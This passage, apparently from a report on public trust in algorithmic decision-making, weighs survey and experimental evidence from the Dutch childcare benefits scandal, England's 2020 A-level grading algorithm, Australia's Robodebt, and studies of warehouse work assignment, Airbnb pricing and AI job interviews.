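Experience of discrimination may lower trust in AI by lowering trust in the institution that uses it. In Nong and Platt's survey, people who had experienced discrimination in health care had less trust in their health system's use of AI. Being treated badly by a hospital is a good reason to doubt how it will use AI. In the German study of legal AI, experiences of discrimination did not predict whether people thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But that study asked about everyday discrimination, such as poor service in shops, rather than discrimination by courts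 or lawyers, and poor service in a shop gives people little reason to distrust a legal chatbot.

Some groups go further and prefer the algorithm, as black Americans did in Miller and Keiser's policing study when they felt that too few of the human decision-makers were black. This may be because, as research on public administration suggests, people often expect officials who share their background to understand them and to use discretion in their favour, or at least without prejudice. Where few officers are black, a black driver may see their discretion as a danger, which a machine that applies one rule to everyone would remove. But the machine would also remove any protection that discretion might give her where many officers are black.

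This preference depends on people's beliefs about the algorithm, which may be wrong. An algorithm trained on the records of a prejudiced police force can reproduce that prejudice while appearing to treat everyone the same. People who turn to such an algorithm to escape human bias could be among those it harms, and their trust would be unwarranted.

Most employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues wanted humans to have more say than AI in managers' decisions, such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. The most popular split, chosen by 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI. Another 29% preferred an equal split, 14% wanted humans alone to decide, and only about one in eight wanted AI to have the larger say. An organisation that followed the majority would give its managers more discretion than people who distrust those managers might want.

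### Worry about bias beside low trust

The percentages of people who worry about bias and who distrust AI can't show that the worry causes the distrust, though reports on public opinion often state both and leave readers to conclude that it does. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of people said that AI made them nervous, and 45% did not say that they trusted AI to avoid discrimination. The second group could fall entirely within the first, or the two might not overlap at all. Only comparing each person's answers to both questions would show which is closer to the truth.

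Even that comparison may reveal little in small surveys. With 100 respondents, researchers have a good chance of detecting a correlation between worry and distrust only if it is about 0.28 or higher. If they found a correlation of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.38.

People who care about fairness may also be more trusting of AI than average. In the tax-fraud experiment, the Fairness Concerned had the highest average trust in AI in general, at 6.38 out of 10, against 5.57 for the Indifferent. They were also the youngest and best-educated group, which may explain some of the difference. If a national poll found strong concern about fairness, many of the concerned respondents could therefore be people who like AI and want it to work properly.

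## What happened to trust after deployed systems were found unfair

After the Dutch public learned that the tax administration had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, taxpayers' average rating of it fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The Covid-19 pandemic happened at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the scandal caused. The effects on trust of two other notorious systems, England's A-level grading algorithm and Australia's Robodebt scheme, are even harder to trace.

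Researchers can compare opinions before and after a scandal, which they can't do with a single poll. Field experiments are better at isolating causes, and usage data record what people do rather than what they say. But most of the evidence from both concerns systems that nobody had found unfair.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by risk. Staff examined the highest-scoring claims. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the national data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful.

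Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Many never learned what they had supposedly done wrong. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

Two yearly surveys were already running long before the scandal. In Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs* (2024), benefit recipients and the organisations that help them grade the benefits office from 1 to 10 on how well it functions. In Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025), taxpayers and tax advisers grade the tax administration the same way.

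| Who gave the grade | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit recipients (benefits office) | 6.64 | 6.50 | 6.03 | 6.27 | 6.05 |
| Organisations that help them (benefits office) | 6.80 | 6.41 | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Individual taxpayers (tax administration) | 6.60 | 6.45 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.92 |
| Tax advisers (tax administration) | 6.51 | 6.58 | 6.62 | 6.45 | 6.43 |

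The average grade given by recipients fell by 0.61 points between 2019 and 2021, and the share who gave a failing grade of 5 or lower rose from 17% to 31%. Taxpayers' grades fell by almost as much. By 2025 taxpayers' average grade had risen to 6.44, close to the 2019 level. The 2023 figure for recipients is less reliable than the earlier ones because the survey switched to a panel with more highly educated people.

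Most of the fall must have come from people whom the office had not falsely accused. If 2% of the recipients surveyed were victims and each of them cut their grade from 6.64 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.11 points, less than a fifth of the actual fall.

Tax advisers are the nearest thing to a comparison group. They lived through the same pandemic and read the same news, but the grades they gave rose slightly between 2019 and 2021. This suggests that ordinary citizens came to see the authorities differently, rather than that the tax administration got worse at handling routine business. It doesn't show that the scandal caused the change, because citizens were also losing trust in the government for other reasons.

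The survey also reflects ordinary changes in opinion. Between 2013 and 2014, well before the scandal became public, the average grade from the organisations that help recipients fell from 6.48 to 5.74, a larger drop than in recipients' grades after the scandal.

#### The pandemic

The pandemic is the main rival explanation for the fall in trust. In *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (2023), Snel, Engbersen and colleagues analysed five surveys of 50,473 Dutch people in total. The share who trusted the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021. The government resigned over the benefits scandal midway through this period, but the researchers found that the decline closely followed growing discontent with pandemic policy.

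Part of the decline in trust was a return to normal after a rise early in the pandemic. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* estimates that the lockdown of March 2020 raised trust in the government by 18%. A comparison that starts in April 2020 therefore overstates any later damage to trust.

Snel and colleagues also found that trust fell by about the same amount among people with and without a migration background. If the scandal had been the main cause, one might expect a larger fall among people with a migration background, since the model singled out non-citizens. But people with a non-Western background made up less than 4% of the respondents in each survey, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The surveys also had no question about the scandal, so the researchers could link the decline to pandemic policy, money worries or health,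 but not to the treatment of parents.

#### Fairness, trust and honesty

Perceived fairness also seems to have fallen. Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2022* reports that citizens' sense that the tax administration treated them justly and respectfully declined in 2020 and had hardly recovered by 2022. In its *Stand van de uitvoering*, the administration blames its own mistakes, saying that errors including the benefits scandal had put trust under pressure. This explanation is plausible given the timing, but the surveys did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

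A grade for how well an office functions does not measure trust. In 2021, after the government had fallen, the benefits office added a trust score based on nine statements about, for example, whether it is honest and treats equal cases equally. Motivaction's *Toeslagenmonitor* (2020), a separate survey of benefit recipients, has a chapter on trust, but its first report is dated 18 December 2020, the day after the inquiry published its findings. Neither source can show how much recipients trusted the office before the scandal.

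Grades and trust can move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, taxpayers' average grade for the tax administration, Belastingdienst, rose from 6.24 to 6.44, while their trust score fell from about 3.2 to 3.0 out of 5. The questions on trust changed that year, but Belastingdienst says this does not explain the whole fall.

Recipients' attitudes to cheating barely changed. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), they rated deliberately claiming too much benefit at 1.81 in 2019 and 1.86 in 2021. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of written answers to parliament, a committee asked why willingness to pay tax had held up while opinions of the tax administration worsened. The state secretary for finance replied that falling trust could reduce willingness to pay, but that nobody could predict whether or when this would happen.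 An earlier fall in trust, in 2014 and 2015, had not reduced it. People may still pay tax to an authority they distrust because they think paying is right or because they fear the penalty.

According to the same answers, the tax administration had no performance indicators for racism or discrimination. It therefore tracked citizens' trust more closely than whether it was discriminating against them.

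### England's A-level grades

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm then set each school's spread of grades, based largely on the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned them in order of rank. A school's top-ranked chemistry student was therefore unlikely to get the top grade if nobody there had recently got it in chemistry.

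The algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' predicted grades. Students in very small classes, which are more common at private schools, kept their teachers' predictions, and these were usually more generous. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias between ethnic or other groups of students. But students objected mainly that their grades depended on their school's past results rather than their own work. That complaint is about individual and procedural fairness, which can't be assessed by comparing ethnic groups.

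The government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them and let students keep their teachers' predictions if these were higher. Soon afterwards, YouGov polled about 2,000 British adults for BCS, the professional body for computing. In the poll, 53% did not trust any organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them, and only 7% trusted the education sector to do so.

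The poll was taken only after the event, so it can't show that the grades destroyed trust in algorithms. Many of the 53% may have felt the same way in July, before most people had heard of Ofqual's algorithm. People also answered just after a week of hostile headlines, and the poll doesn't show whether they would have given the same answers a year later.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government introduced Robodebt in 2016 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two differed and the person could not prove the reported figures were right, the system could raise a debt.

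The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no earnings while on benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would count that A$500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, or A$6,500 in all.

The debts were often wrong, and people had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years before. Both problems were unfair in ways that have little to do with fairness metrics. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

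The available measures of trust are too broad or started too late to show the effect of Robodebt. In the Australian Election Study, a survey of voters after each national election, the share who said people in government could be trusted was 26% in 2016, 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022. Trust in government in general therefore hardly changed between the first two surveys, and Robodebt ran for most of that period. But the 2019 survey came before the government conceded that the debts were unlawful, and a new party had just taken office at the time of the 2022 survey. The government's own regular survey of trust in public services began in 2019, almost three years after Robodebt did.

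An average for all voters could also hide a much larger fall among benefit recipients.

### How much the algorithms were to blame

In the Netherlands, the algorithm selected which parents to examine but did not determine how they were treated afterwards. The rule that parents must repay everything came from officials' reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Officials then resisted complaints for years, and many families waited years more for compensation. Parents selected by a model that ignored citizenship would still have faced the same treatment.

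The harsh policy also made the model's discrimination more costly. Suppose the model selected 4% of non-citizens and 2% of citizens for examination, and everyone selected lost €20,000. Non-citizens would then lose an average of €400 more than citizens. If the penalty were €200, the average difference would be €4, even though the model would be just as biased. A survey taken after the scandal measures people's reaction to the whole process, so it can't show how they would react to the same bias in a system that did less harm.

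The algorithm and the policy are harder to separate in Robodebt, because income averaging was the policy. Australian officials had used averaging before, but with more checking by staff. Automation removed most of that checking and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The formula was simple enough to work out by hand. People angry about Robodebt may have blamed ministers more than technology, which would have been partly justified.

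England's case comes closest to a failure of the algorithm alone, since the algorithm set the grades directly and the government reversed them within days. But ministers had decided to hold down grade inflation, and students were already anxious about cancelled exams. If quick redress limits the damage to trust, trust should have recovered faster in England than in the Netherlands. The figures above can't show whether it did, because the English and Dutch surveys asked different questions about different institutions.

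### What such cases can prove

The average fall in trust after famous scandals probably overstates the effect of ordinary algorithmic unfairness. Cases become scandals because the harm was severe, the authorities denied it or journalists found sympathetic victims. A lender whose model approves somewhat fewer creditworthy applicants from one group might never make the news, and its customers' trust would then not change.

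National averages, by contrast, can hide a large effect on a small group. The three cases therefore don't settle how large the effect on trust is, but they show that trust in an institution can survive a serious injustice to some of the people it serves.

Some recent work asserts the effect without measuring it. For the dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI, and wrote that biased systems perpetuate harm that shapes public trust in technology. The interviews are useful evidence of how practitioners see bias, and several interviewees described ethical standards that nobody enforces and deadlines that leave little time for fairness. But interviews with nine professionals can't show what the public thinks or whether its opinion has changed. The Federation of American Scientists similarly explained low public trust by listing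 real harms, without showing that those harms caused it.

### Whether distrust spreads to other systems

One system's failure may damage trust in other systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies in which 3,724 people read about mistakes by either an algorithm or a person in a government job. Several of the texts were based on news reports of real cases, including Michigan's false accusations of unemployment fraud.

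In one study, participants read that Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a sample of people who worked or had trained in computing and technology, so ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain it.

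Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from algorithms than from people because they see algorithms as all alike. To test this, they told some participants that the algorithms or people doing such work had little in common. The gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer significant. Telling participants that a person oversaw the algorithm also removed the effect.

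Distrust could stop people from claiming what they are entitled to, even when the system handling their claims is accurate. After reading about a failure of the same kind elsewhere, participants in three of the studies said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits, family benefits or consumer protection if an algorithm handled the cases than if a person did. The differences ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 points on seven-point scales.

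One of the smaller studies measured trust directly. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed in child protection work in one county. They then rated their trust in a police department in another state that used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department that used an algorithm and 4.02 for the one that used a person.

That gap is much larger than any effect of bias in the experiments on fictional systems, but it doesn't measure the damage done by the failure. Every participant read about a failure, so there is no comparison group to show how much people trusted such departments to begin with. Many people may dislike the use of an algorithm in child protection however well it works. Reassurance about differences removed the gap in expected mistakes, which is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms as the cause of that gap.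 Longoni and colleagues did not repeat this test for trust in the police.

The texts also described wrong decisions more than unequal ones. Someone who learns that an algorithm miscalculated most benefits has reason to doubt its competence, regardless of how it affected different groups. The researchers left open what happens when it is debatable whether a decision was wrong, as it often is when fairness metrics conflict.

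People feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and Longoni and colleagues cite a study in which brands suffered less from harm caused by an algorithm. Together with their own results, this research suggests that a company with a biased system may escape some of the blame, while developers of better systems lose trust through no fault of their own. Each company would then have too little reason to make its own system fair.

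### Work that an algorithm assigns

Workers in a Chinese warehouse thought an algorithm was fairer than a human, although both assigned work by the same rule. Bai, Dai and colleagues ran the experiment with the online retailer Alibaba and reported it in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022). Half of the workers, chosen at random, got their lists of products to collect from a machine, and the other half got them from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm, according to Olin Blog.

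In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, workers who dealt with the machine rated task assignment as about one standard deviation fairer and worked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. Another experiment with different warehouse workers produced similar results.

The rule was the same, so a difference in algorithmic fairness can't explain the results. Workers may have suspected the human, but not the machine, of giving easy lists to friends. The experiment is good evidence that who appears to make a decision affects both perceived fairness and behaviour. It is weaker evidence that perceived fairness caused the extra productivity, since the researchers did not vary it separately. Working with a machine might also have raised productivity by saving time or avoiding awkward conversations.

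An algorithm that makes different decisions from a human can lower productivity. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists. The managers had been using their own judgement to match cases to analysts, and any benefit from a sense of impartiality was too small to make up for losing that judgement.

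Knowing that AI is involved can also reduce productivity. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this in a company that used AI to give employees feedback. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports that the AI's feedback improved employees' performance, but telling them that the feedback came from AI reduced their performance. A company would then have a commercial reason to hide the AI, which conflicts with the transparency that most guidelines require.

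These studies disagree partly because workers compare AI with different managers. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that productivity has risen under AI management when workers valued its consistency, particularly if they expected a human to be biased. Other workers miss respect and empathy. In the paper's experiment, 382 people did tasks in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft. An AI manager gave them lower ratings and cut their wages by 40%, yet their motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. If people accept harsh treatment from a machine because it seems impartial, their continued trust is weak evidence that they are being treated well.

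### Airbnb hosts and job applicants

People may also avoid an algorithm that would help them. Shunyuan Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed 9,396 Airbnb listings in seven American cities to study a free tool that sets prices for hosts. Before Airbnb introduced the tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than black hosts with similar properties. Hosts who adopted it charged 5.7% less on average but earned 8.6% more, because they got more bookings. Among adopters, the racial gap shrank by 71%, to about $3.50 a day.

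Black hosts, however, were 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool. As a result, the gap among all hosts widened after the tool was introduced. The gap narrowed among hosts who used the tool, so an auditor who checked only those hosts would have concluded that it improved fairness.

The data show who adopted the tool but not why. Distrust may explain the low uptake, since black guests had already complained of discrimination on Airbnb, but some hosts may not have noticed the tool, and others may have thought its prices too low. The study is therefore better evidence that uptake can determine whether a system reduces inequality than that past unfairness kept black hosts away.

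Experiments with job applicants offer a more direct test, because researchers can decide at random what to tell them. Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci (2023) told some applicants for a real technology job that AI would assess them and others that a human would. The gap between men's and women's completion rates was smaller when AI was the assessor. A survey by the same researchers suggests that this was because women expected less bias from AI. As in the warehouse, people's expectations of the human mattered as much as their knowledge of the machine.

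Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some had an interview with an AI voice system, some with a human recruiter, and some could choose. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants accepted job offers at similar rates after both kinds of interview. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so applicants were trusting the AI only to conduct the interview. Some may have chosen the AI because they could do the interview at any hour.

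None of these applicants had reason to think a court might find the system discriminatory, but some applicants in the United States now do. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, but did not find that the tools discriminate.

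Researchers could compare how often older people complete job applications before and after hearing of the Workday case, both at employers that use the software and at employers that don't. If they completed applications just as often, that would not prove they still trusted the software, because thousands of employers use Workday and someone who needs a job may apply through a system she believes is biased against her.
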